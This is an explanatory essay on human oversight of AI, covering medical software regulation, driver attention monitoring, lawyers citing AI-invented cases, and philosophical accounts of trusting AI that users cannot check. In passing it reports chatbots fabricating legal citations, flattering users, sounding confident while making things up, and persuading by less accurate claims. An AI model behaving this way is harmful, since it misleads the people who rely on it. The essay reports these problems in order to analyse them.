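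The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or continuous signals such as heart traces, so programs that mark mammograms and colonoscopy video would remain devices even if they were easy to check. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also remains a device, because the exemption covers only software that advises professionals.

The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in its current form on 29 January 2026, describes how the agency interprets these conditions. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs and how they tested it. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. The FDA adds that some developers may need to test with users whether the software permits independent review.

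Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the independent review condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA gives the example of a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this program, but it would if the program predicted trouble in the next 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which urgent software automatically failed another of the four conditions. Urgency now matters mainly for the independent review condition.

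The exemption requires only that the doctor be able to check a recommendation, and it defines that ability by the developer's intentions and design. In practice, it also depends on how much time she has. A program for non-urgent advice may give her everything she needs to review a recommendation, but she may have only 36 seconds for the patient's message. She could check faster if the program showed the guideline it applied next to the patient's blood result.

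Congress has in effect let the doctor's review replace the regulator's for some programs. If the doctor doesn't check the advice of an exempt program, it's possible that nobody independent of the developer has checked it. The FDA can regulate programs that don't qualify for the exemption as devices, and certification may reduce the need for the doctor to be attentive.

### Watching the driver

Car regulators have gone furthest in trying to measure attention. They draw on a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car can drive itself only under certain conditions. The driver need not watch the road while it does so, but she must take over when the system signals her to.

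German traffic law lets the driver of a car with such a system turn her attention away from the road, but she must stay ready to notice a request to take over or obvious signs that the system can no longer work as intended. This is very close to Hauswald's idea of vigilance. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to check that she is available. The car must treat her as unavailable unless at least two indicators, such as blinking or a movement of the controls, have shown in the last 30 seconds that she is available. A sleeping driver should fail this test, but one reading on the car's built-in screen can pass. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself.

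A driver using Level 2 automation is supposed to watch the road all the time, and many cars have estimated her attention from the force of her hands on the steering wheel. But she can hold the wheel while reading her phone. Newer cars use a camera to track her head or eyes, and since July 2026 EU law has required all new cars to warn a distracted driver, whether or not the car can steer itself. A camera can detect where she is looking but not whether her mind is wandering.

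In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It had reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half, some for insufficient data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks, but after further crashes the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. These figures don't show how often drivers stopped paying attention or how many crashes attentive drivers prevented.

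Other companies' safeguards were not much better. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The institute also studied 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles, they set off 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They usually responded within seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and over the weeks they let fewer reminders escalate. But they did not become more attentive overall, and seem to have learned how long they could do something else before the next reminder.

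### Lawyers and invented cases

English courts expect lawyers to check the cases they cite. The leading judgment is the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of actual or suspected AI use. In one, a barrister in a claim about emergency housing had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI for research, though she later said she might have read AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The court thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would have been contempt of court, but the court chose not to begin proceedings. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

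The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. The same duty applies when a lawyer relies on someone else's AI research, just as she is responsible for a trainee's work. A lawyer who puts false citations before a court can expect to be referred to her regulator, and in the worst cases could go to prison. She is therefore not excused because she was able to check the results or felt she was reading carefully.

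This demand is reasonable partly because citations are easy to check. A search of a free website would have shown in minutes that the five cases did not exist. Other errors take more work to catch. The barrister also wrote that the council had a duty to house her client during a review, and someone had to read the statute to see that it provides only that the council "may" do so. If an AI cites a real case for a point the court did not decide, the error could take longer still to find.

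The court justified the duty partly by finding that free chatbots were not capable of reliable legal research in June 2025. Better tools might weaken that reason, but the comparison with a trainee would still apply, because a partner may check less of an excellent trainee's work but is still responsible for all of it.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore make it seem legitimate for governments to use flawed or controversial algorithms. Suppose a city wants to buy software that scores families for the risk of child neglect. Councillors worry about its errors, and the agency assures them that a social worker will make every final decision. If she can't tell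 which scores are wrong, her review offers little protection. But because of the assurance, the councillors may approve software they would never have allowed to decide alone.

The experiments on checking and the long history of research on monitoring give Green's first claim a good deal of support, but it goes too far as a general claim about people. Human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, and cardiologists caught most of an AI's serious fabrications. People can oversee some systems well, and a rule that requires oversight everywhere doesn't distinguish those systems from the rest.

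His second claim also depends on what a government would do without the oversight rule. If the city would otherwise have rejected the software, the social worker's presence did harm. If it would have used the software anyway, with nobody reviewing the scores, even a poor reviewer might help, as long as she corrected more scores than she made worse.

This objection applies less to the AI Act than to the American exemption. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to the Act's other requirements, and it is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. Under the American exemption, a clinical program avoids device regulation because a doctor is supposed to be able to check it.

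### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who works with a complex automated system can be blamed for an accident when the system fails, even if she had little control over it. Elish compares her to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, she protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

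In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

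She was partly to blame, because she could have put the phone away. But Uber had given her the kind of job that Mackworth's subjects did badly within half an hour, and had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. If she had been watching the road and missed the pedestrian because her mind had wandered, the case for blaming her would have been much weaker, but the law might still have treated her as the driver.

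Blame seems fairer when the person had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. The barrister had time and free access to the judgments. A recruiter with 400 applications to review before lunch has the authority to overrule the ranking but little opportunity to use it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users, although developers and employers control much of what users need to do it.

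### Testing the overseer

One reply to Green is that an organisation can test whether oversight works before it starts using the system. Suppose the recruitment firm gives ten recruiters an ordinary day's applications and plants 20 errors in each batch, such as a qualified nurse whom the AI has ranked low because it misread her licence. If the recruiters catch 60 of the 200 errors, their true rate is probably between about 24% and 37%, ignoring differences between them. The firm would learn much less from testing one recruiter who caught 6 out of 20, since her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The firm would also have to count the correct rankings that the recruiters overturned. It would then know, before any applicant was affected, whether the recruiters' changes did more harm than good.

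It is less clear what result should count as a pass. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough. A 30% catch rate might be useful for typing errors but unacceptable for false face matches. A test on the first day also can't show how the recruiters will perform after a year, so the firm would need to keep planting errors.

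Agents are harder to test. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that most organisations can't afford to test its long sequences of actions thoroughly. A firm can prepare 200 realistic job applications much more easily than 200 realistic afternoon-long sessions with a coding agent.

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency claims. Under his proposal, the public could then review and approve the plan. But the text of Article 14 does not require a provider to measure how many errors overseers catch. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could recommend such measurements in them.

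### Keeping someone answerable

Another reply is that oversight rules are valuable even when the overseer misses errors, because they keep someone accountable. A job applicant rejected with the help of a ranking tool can ask the recruiter for reasons and challenge them. If the tool had decided alone, the firm might blame the supplier, and the supplier might blame the data.

But the person held responsible need not be the one closest to the mistake. In the *Ayinde* case, a paralegal sent the council an email that brushed off the fake citations as errors the lawyers could easily explain. She seemed to have written it, but the High Court of Justice cleared her completely after internal emails showed that the barrister had drafted it and a solicitor had approved it. Without those records, the blame might have stayed with the most junior person, as Elish's account could lead us to fear. The court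 also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future it may ask what they did to make sure their lawyers understood their duties.

A law can also hold a company responsible for its product and require much less of the user. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, even if nobody inside is watching the road. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but she must still respond if the car signals her to take over.

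## Is trust justified when the user cannot check?

Many users of AI cannot check what the system does, and few have a law like the UK's Automated Vehicles Act to protect them. Suppose a nurse uses an AI system to translate discharge instructions into Vietnamese, which she can't read. She may be rested, careful and sceptical, and still not know whether the page tells her patient to take the tablets before meals or after them. Under the attention condition, she shouldn't trust the system at all. But she used to give the same instructions to a human interpreter, whose work she couldn't check either. If it was reasonable to trust him, the condition seems too strict.

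### Experts whose reasons we cannot follow

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends trust of this kind. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, though he has never seen the evidence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can gather the evidence for more than a small part of what they believe. There is too much of it, and much of it takes years of training or a talent they may lack.
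2. A layperson can still have good reasons to think that an expert has done the necessary work, and so has good reasons for a claim.
3. This gives the layperson a good reason to believe the claim, even though she has no evidence for it herself. Otherwise, a large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.
4. The expert's judgement on the subject is better than hers, so if she substitutes her own, she will usually end up with worse beliefs.
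5. She should therefore defer to the expert, even if the expert rejects an objection that still seems good to her.

Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He thinks this applies to experts too. He describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

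Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert. She may suspect that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for a colleague. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement where she can. She can also ask other experts about this one, although that only extends her reliance on experts. So Hardwig's layperson still has an active role, but she examines the source instead of the claim. The nurse, for example, can't check the interpreter's Vietnamese, but she can ask whether he is qualified and whether patients have complained.

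### Where the chain ends

Hardwig says that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. The interpreter has it because he reads both languages and has looked at this page. Nobody behind the AI system's translation has looked at this page. The system's developers can't trace how it chose each word, and the linguists who tested it read other pages.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that being unable to check AI is a serious problem for science. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they can't check. On the view she defends, this is acceptable because colleagues are accountable for their work, and because training, peer review and good records keep trust reasonable. Scientists also rely on complicated instruments, as long as some trustworthy person understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it.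 Koskinen thinks that nobody can do this for an AI system whose workings are too complex for anyone to grasp.

In the reply *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) rejects her claim that people can't take appropriate responsibility for such systems. Another reply, *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample from scientific practice.

Protein predictions support the replies well, because researchers can compare them with structures measured in a laboratory. After enough comparisons, they have evidence of how reliable the system is, though not of whether its next prediction is correct. Linguists can similarly compare translations with the originals. If they find 1,980 out of 2,000 correct, the nurse's chain ends with people who have evidence that the system is usually right. This is weaker evidence than Hardwig had in mind, but the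 interpreter's certificate also shows only that he is usually right.

The two cases still differ, because the interpreter may notice that a sentence is ambiguous and phone the doctor. Trust in a thermometer is justified because somebody understands why it works, which isn't true of the system. The philosopher Duede argues that scientists' reasons for believing this kind of AI is reliable can't be reduced to their reasons for trusting either instruments or experts. So Hardwig's argument doesn't automatically apply here, and anyone who wants to base trust on the system has to explain what counts as good evidence that it is reliable.

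### Evidence from outside the system

Durán and Formanek (2018) offer such an explanation in *Grounds for trust* and call it computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to follow. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next will probably be good too.

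Goldman's idea does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers should be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable, and they describe four sources of evidence. The last column shows how these apply to the nurse's system.

| Source | What it involves | For the translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program calculates correctly and that its results match reality | Engineers test the code, and linguists compare translations with the originals |
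| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether different models give the same result | Two separately built systems produce the same meaning |
| History of successes and failures | Using methods that have worked before | Developers avoid a method that dropped the word "not" in an earlier product |
| Expert knowledge | Drawing on people who know the field | Vietnamese-speaking doctors judge the medical terms |

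They consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself, and verification and validation stronger evidence. None of this evidence requires the nurse to be alert or anyone to see how the system works internally.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone doesn't make a system reliable. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and reported about 95% accuracy. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category, and nothing scientists know about it justifies inferring it from the curve of a mouth. A system may also be reliable only in some places. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the US, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction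 of its answers came close to those of local doctors. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result from another country will hold at home, even though disagreeing with local doctors doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a system can count as reliable and still fail terribly. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, imagine a medical AI that usually agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system still counts as reliable because it is right most of the time, and they ask whether doctors may go on relying on it. They also worry that when only a few kinds of evidence are available, those few will count for too much. If the translation system's developer has tested it only on news articles, for example, the nurse can learn little from a high score about how well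 it translates discharge instructions.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor may have good evidence that an AI system is reliable and still not *know* that its answer about his patient is right, because from his position it could easily be false. That may be correct, but the doctor has to decide, and it can be reasonable to act on the best evidence available without knowing that the answer is right. The nurse didn't know that the interpreter's page was right either. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends trusting AI that nobody can explain when its past performance is sound evidence that it is reliable. But the objection does show that the nurse needs to know how bad the rare errors are, as well as how rare they are.

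### Doing what it is for

The philosophers Simion and Kelp hold that being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its function. On this account, we don't need to ask whether a machine can have goodwill.

An artefact can have two kinds of function. One is what its designers intend it to do. The other is the useful thing that earlier artefacts of its kind did, which led people to keep making them. Knives, for example, exist today partly because earlier knives cut well. If the two functions conflict, the second takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting AI designed so that it can't recognise simple tumours. It works as its designers planned, but it isn't trustworthy, because people keep making such systems to find tumours. Similarly, a translation system that omits warnings to make the text read smoothly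 would not be trustworthy, even if its developer wanted smooth text above all.

This helps testers decide what to measure and explains why only some systems need to give reasons. A credit-scoring system should explain a refusal so that the applicant can do better next time, but a patient may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis.

Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents or reduce it to mere reliability. This general problem seems to be the main difficulty here. Simion and Kelp want to avoid both options, but their test, whether a machine dependably does what it is for, sounds like a test of reliability, and a sharp knife would pass it. Purves and colleagues propose instead that an AI system is trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally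 important facts of the situation, and comes with public evidence of both. They apply this only to systems that help decide who qualifies for some benefit or harm, so it would cover the insurer's risk score but not the nurse's translations.

That objection may not matter to the nurse, since she needs a reliable system. A more practical difficulty is that a general chatbot has no single function. People use it to translate, to write code and for company, and it may stay in use partly because they enjoy its flattery. It would be odd to conclude that it has an obligation to flatter them. Simion and Kelp could answer that only real benefits create obligations, but then someone has to decide which benefits are real.

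### When a human check lowers accuracy

The case against the attention condition becomes stronger if checking makes results worse. Under the checking rule, this happens when a bookkeeper spoils correct recommendations more often than she fixes wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, and in nearly all of them the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

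On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They did worse on tasks that involved making decisions. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text, they did better on average, but only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this kind and the gain could have been due to chance. The combination also tended to do better than the better of the two when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

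In the bird experiment, the AI helped people even though it was weaker than they were, probably because people who know a subject well can tell when a suggestion is worth taking. In the hotel experiment, people knew too little to see which of the AI's answers to overrule, so their changes introduced more errors than they fixed.

These results don't show that people should stop using their judgement. People working with AI usually did better than people alone. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most current systems existed. The researchers had to test people and AI separately to learn which did better, and a hospital that hasn't done such a test doesn't know whether its staff or the AI would do better.

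Later experiments have found the same loss with chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But the researchers wrote its instructions carefully, and the cases already included the relevant facts, though collecting those facts is much of a doctor's work.

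*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) shows how a chatbot's high score when tested alone can mislead people deciding whether to trust it. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public short medical scenarios. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people without them. This was partly because users left out important details when they described the problem.

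These studies count against the idea that adding a person makes a system safer, but also against basing trust on how the system performs by itself. Trust should depend on how well the whole process works, including what people do in it.

### Testing the whole process

Breast screening provides a rare example of such a test. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones. The AI also marked areas that looked suspicious.

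| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms (1.5% compared with 1.4%). Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they include those that screening missed. There were 12% fewer of these in the AI group, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial team could therefore conclude that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been ones that would never have caused harm.

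In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and people, not the software, decided which women to call back. Most examinations, however, no longer had a second reader. The trial therefore did not test what would happen if no one read the mammograms.

But the trial does provide evidence about screening by radiologists who are sometimes inattentive. Radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong suggestions, and some in Sweden may have done so too. If they did, the trial's results already include the cancers they missed. A woman deciding whether to attend screening doesn't have to know how alert her radiologist is, because the trial included times when radiologists were less alert. She can't read a mammogram, but she has good reason to trust the process. Another clinic, with different software or less experienced radiologists, would need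 its own evidence.

### What an interpreter has that software lacks

Most AI systems have not been tested in anything like the MASAI trial. A defender of the attention condition can also point out that human experts offer more than a good record. The nurse's interpreter trained for years, can lose his certificate, and works with colleagues who would notice if he kept making mistakes. Companies and regulators can create similar safeguards for AI, such as independent tests and a developer who compensates people for harm. But if the nurse uses a free chatbot whose terms disclaim responsibility, she has none of these safeguards, and the comparison with a certified interpreter doesn't justify her trust.

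Evidence that an AI system is reliable also goes out of date faster than evidence about a person. An interpreter who passed his exam in March will have much the same skills in June, but an update can change the translation system or the history teacher's chatbot overnight. The hospital could insist on keeping the tested version, or repeat the test after every update.

A further problem is that hospitals using the same system share its errors. Suppose the system translates "reduce the steroid dose gradually" as "stop taking the steroid". Stopping suddenly can be dangerous after long treatment. An interpreter who made this mistake would endanger patients at one hospital. If 200 hospitals use the system, it makes the mistake at all of them, and a nurse who checks with one of the others gets the same wrong answer. But a shared error is easier to fix, because the developer can correct it for all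 200 hospitals at once.

A system with good average accuracy can also do badly on unusual cases. Suppose 1% of discharge instructions are unusual, and the system gets 99.5% of the ordinary ones right but only half of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but its translation for a patient with an odd combination of drugs is as likely to be wrong as right. The nurse can tell from the English text that the instructions are unusual. If she knows that the testers used routine instructions, she can call an interpreter for the others. Her attention is therefore useful even though she can't check the Vietnamese translation.

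Finally, the people who test the translations get tired too. Suppose a linguist reads 2,000 translations that contain 20 errors and misses 30% of them. She finds 14 and reports an accuracy of 99.3% instead of 99%. If a second linguist reads the same translations and is equally likely to miss each error, independently of the first, together they will find about 18. The hospital can also plant known errors to learn how many its testers miss. Trust based on tests still depends on someone's attention, but testers can take breaks and work without a patient waiting, so they should miss less than the nurse would at the end of a shift.

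### A checker who is outmatched

Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt the attention condition's assumption that an attentive, critical person is fairly well protected. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

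People can be persuaded without being deceived, and someone who gives to a good charity after hearing a good argument hasn't made a mistake. The finding would be less worrying if AI persuaded people only of what is true, but an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

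Suppose the nurse suspects a translation is wrong and asks the chatbot. It gives her a fluent explanation of Vietnamese grammar, which she can't assess but finds reassuring. She has been attentive and critical, yet she may be more confident in an error than if she had never asked. Hardwig thought a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious frauds. On that view, they would not expose a system that answers objections better than most experts do. She would do better to show the page to someone who reads Vietnamese. A defender could say a critical person would have done so from the start. That seems fair, but then the protection comes from the other reader, and being critical helps only if it leads her to find one.

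### Attention from some people, but not every user

An intermediate view is that every AI system needs attentive people somewhere, but they need not be its users. Testers examine the system before anyone relies on it, auditors check that the tests were done honestly and are still current, and other people report failures. Science works somewhat like this. No physicist checks everything she relies on, but others can check it if they need to. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to people working with AI. It counts practices that keep a system's reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible over time" as part of the evidence for that system.

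Defenders of this view must show that such people exist for the particular system and the way people use it. It isn't enough that somebody could audit a translation system, or that an employer has put an overseer's name on a chart. Defenders must also show that these people would find serious failures soon enough and could then get the system corrected or withdrawn.

Having many users helps developers find rare errors. Suppose a dangerous error occurs in one translated page in 10,000. A clinic that translates 20 pages a day will see it about once every 500 days, and may not recognise it. If all users together translate 50,000 pages a day, the error occurs five times a day. Even if people notice and report only one error in a hundred, the developer will receive a report about every 20 days. By the first report, however, the system will have made the error about 100 times, which might be acceptable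 if the error garbles an appointment letter but not if it states a fatal dose.

Many of the reports will come from users or the people they serve. If the nurse never asks why a patient came back ill, the developer may never learn of the failure. Each nurse could reasonably think that her attention makes little difference when thousands of others use the system, but if they all stop paying attention, none of them will report failures. The intermediate view therefore can't excuse every user from paying attention unless somebody else follows up with patients and looks for harm.

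Users also need a reason to believe others are paying attention. Hardwig's layperson is justified because she has good reasons to think the expert has done the work. A nurse who trusts the system because its pages look professional has no such reason, even if the system is excellent, and she would trust a bad one just as readily. Without learning Vietnamese or reading the test data herself, she should be able to find out who tested this version, on what kind of instructions, and whom to tell when a patient misunderstands one.

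## Is there reason to keep thinking critically if the AI is usually right?

Suppose a woman is helping her 84-year-old father, who has fallen twice this year, decide whether to move into a care home. An AI system estimates his risk of a serious fall in the next year at 40%. In good tests that followed thousands of similar patients, the system predicted falls better than relatives or doctors did, and people who adjusted its estimates usually made them worse.

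If catching errors were the only reason to think critically about the estimate, she could now stop. But philosophers have given other reasons for people to think for themselves, and some might still apply.

### A right answer without understanding

The daughter may believe the 40% figure without knowing why it is so high. If her father falls because he gets up in the dark, a night light might help. If one of his tablets makes him dizzy, his doctor could change it. She can't tell from the figure alone which of these to try, and she can't use it to explain the danger to him.

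Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from understanding why it is. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) applies the distinction to morality. She thinks a person can take a moral belief on someone else's authority but can't get moral understanding that way, although other people can help them towards it.

Wanting to understand an answer is a reason to ask questions about it without being a reason to doubt it. A student can be certain that the answer in the back of a textbook is right and still work backwards from it to see why. The daughter can trust the estimate completely while asking what it is based on. The need for understanding is therefore a reason to stay curious, but it doesn't support the attention condition as a limit on trust.

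She may also need less understanding if she always has the AI with her. When the doctor changes her father's tablets, she can ask it for a new estimate. But she won't think to mention the tablets unless she realises they matter.

Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, points out that for nearly any question, somebody else is better placed to find the answer, so a person who takes the question seriously should usually ask them. He argues that working on it herself can still be valuable, even if she fails. The daughter might spend an evening trying to work out why her father falls, reach the wrong conclusion, and still have better questions for his doctor. That seems right, but an evening is a long time, and few people would spend one working out why a bus doesn't run on Sundays.

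### Can a person think for herself by deferring?

Another worry is that someone who believes whatever a machine tells her has given up her intellectual autonomy. *Introduction*, an essay on puzzles about epistemic autonomy, describes a demanding view on which autonomous people rely on themselves and are responsible for justifying their own beliefs. Some philosophers who think this way regard depending on others as a kind of free-riding. On this view, someone who believes whatever the machine tells her falls short of autonomy, however accurate the machine is.

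Zagzebski argues that a person who governs her own thinking will sometimes defer. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A reflective person wants her beliefs to be true and to fit together.
2. She can't show that her own faculties lead to the truth without using those same faculties, so she has to begin by trusting them.
3. Other people have similar faculties, so if she is consistent, she will give their beliefs some weight too.
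4. When she reflects carefully, she will judge that some of them are more likely than she is to be right about certain subjects.
5. On those subjects, she is more likely to get the true beliefs she wants by believing what they believe than by working out the answer herself.

So she is using her own judgement when she defers. The third step doesn't carry over to an AI system, because its workings are very unlike the daughter's, but the fourth requires only evidence that the source is more accurate, which she has. Zagzebski accepts that a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, and *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds thermometers as another example. But Zagzebski thinks authority between people is stronger, because it involves trust between them.

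Zagzebski also holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. She calls this pre-emption and borrows the argument for it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Someone who keeps weighing her own opinion against a better judge's will sometimes overrule the judge, and she will be right less often than if she had deferred. This happened to the bookkeeper who overturned the recommendations of a 99% accurate AI.

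*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls this a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results. The daughter's case could produce one. She has noticed that both falls happened at night, but if the estimate replaces all her own reasons for thinking he is in danger, she loses the observation that would lead her to buy a night light. It seems sensible for her to let the system settle how likely a fall is and use her observation to decide what to do about it, but then she has to keep thinking about the subject.

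Arnon Keren raises a different objection, that a person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgement instead of deferring, which may be better if she minds being wrong more than not knowing. Zagzebski replies that the authority has the same option, so the person should suspend judgement when the authority says the evidence is inconclusive. That advice works with a careful doctor, but less well with a chatbot that sounds confident when it is making things up. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult such an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know".

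Other philosophers describe autonomy as managing one's reliance well. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* (Matheson, 2021) describes the virtue as relying on one's own thinking to an appropriate degree, and faults an imagined Maverick who refuses to take anyone's word for anything. Carter and Levy, in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, argue that any autonomy worth valuing requires depending on other people and on technology. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that designers should protect users' ability to adjust how far they defer to a system and to inspect and contest its output.

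On these accounts, the daughter should know which questions the tests covered and notice when she starts asking about something else. Zagzebski demands almost as much, because she thinks only a person's own conscientious judgement justifies an authority, and the person may withdraw that judgement. Zagzebski allows a church member to reject a particular teaching, though a member who often does this has less reason to treat the church as an authority.

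So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither expects the daughter to check the 40%, and both would object if she deferred out of habit without ever judging whether the system was any good. Asking the system whether she should trust it would be no better.

### When someone asks for reasons

Suppose the father moves into the home and later asks his daughter why she thought he should. She says that the AI recommended it and is usually right. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) ask how AI tools that extend a person's thinking affect that person's status as a moral agent. The father's question raises the narrower issue of whether his daughter can answer for a decision if she never considered the reasons for it.

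In one sense, the daughter can answer for a decision she made by relying on the system. A government minister answers for letters that her officials wrote and she never read. If one of them is wrong, she apologises, corrects it and changes how the office works. Many legal rules about blame rely on this kind of responsibility. The daughter can also defend her choice to rely on the system, since its record is a real reason to do so. For some decisions, nobody wants any other reason. A builder who takes the size of a beam from a published table doesn't have to show the homeowner how it was calculated.

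But the father wants to know how his daughter weighed his wish to stay in his own house. If she asks the AI for its reasons and reads them out, she is only speaking for the AI, because those reasons played no part in her decision. He also can't argue with her properly. If he says that his neighbour looks in every morning, she can't tell him whether that changes anything without asking the AI again.

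A critic who cares most about accuracy could say that people should prefer a good decision from someone who can't explain it to a bad one from someone who can. For a diagnosis, most people probably would. But being told where to live is different, partly because the person affected may be entitled to have whoever decided consider their objection, even if it doesn't change the decision.

This reason for thinking critically depends on the person's role. It applies to a judge, a recruiter who rejects an applicant, and a daughter who decides for her father, because their decisions affect someone who can reasonably ask why. It doesn't apply to someone who lets an AI choose a film for her to watch that evening. Even where it applies, the person can satisfy it by considering the grounds for the decision properly once, before making it.
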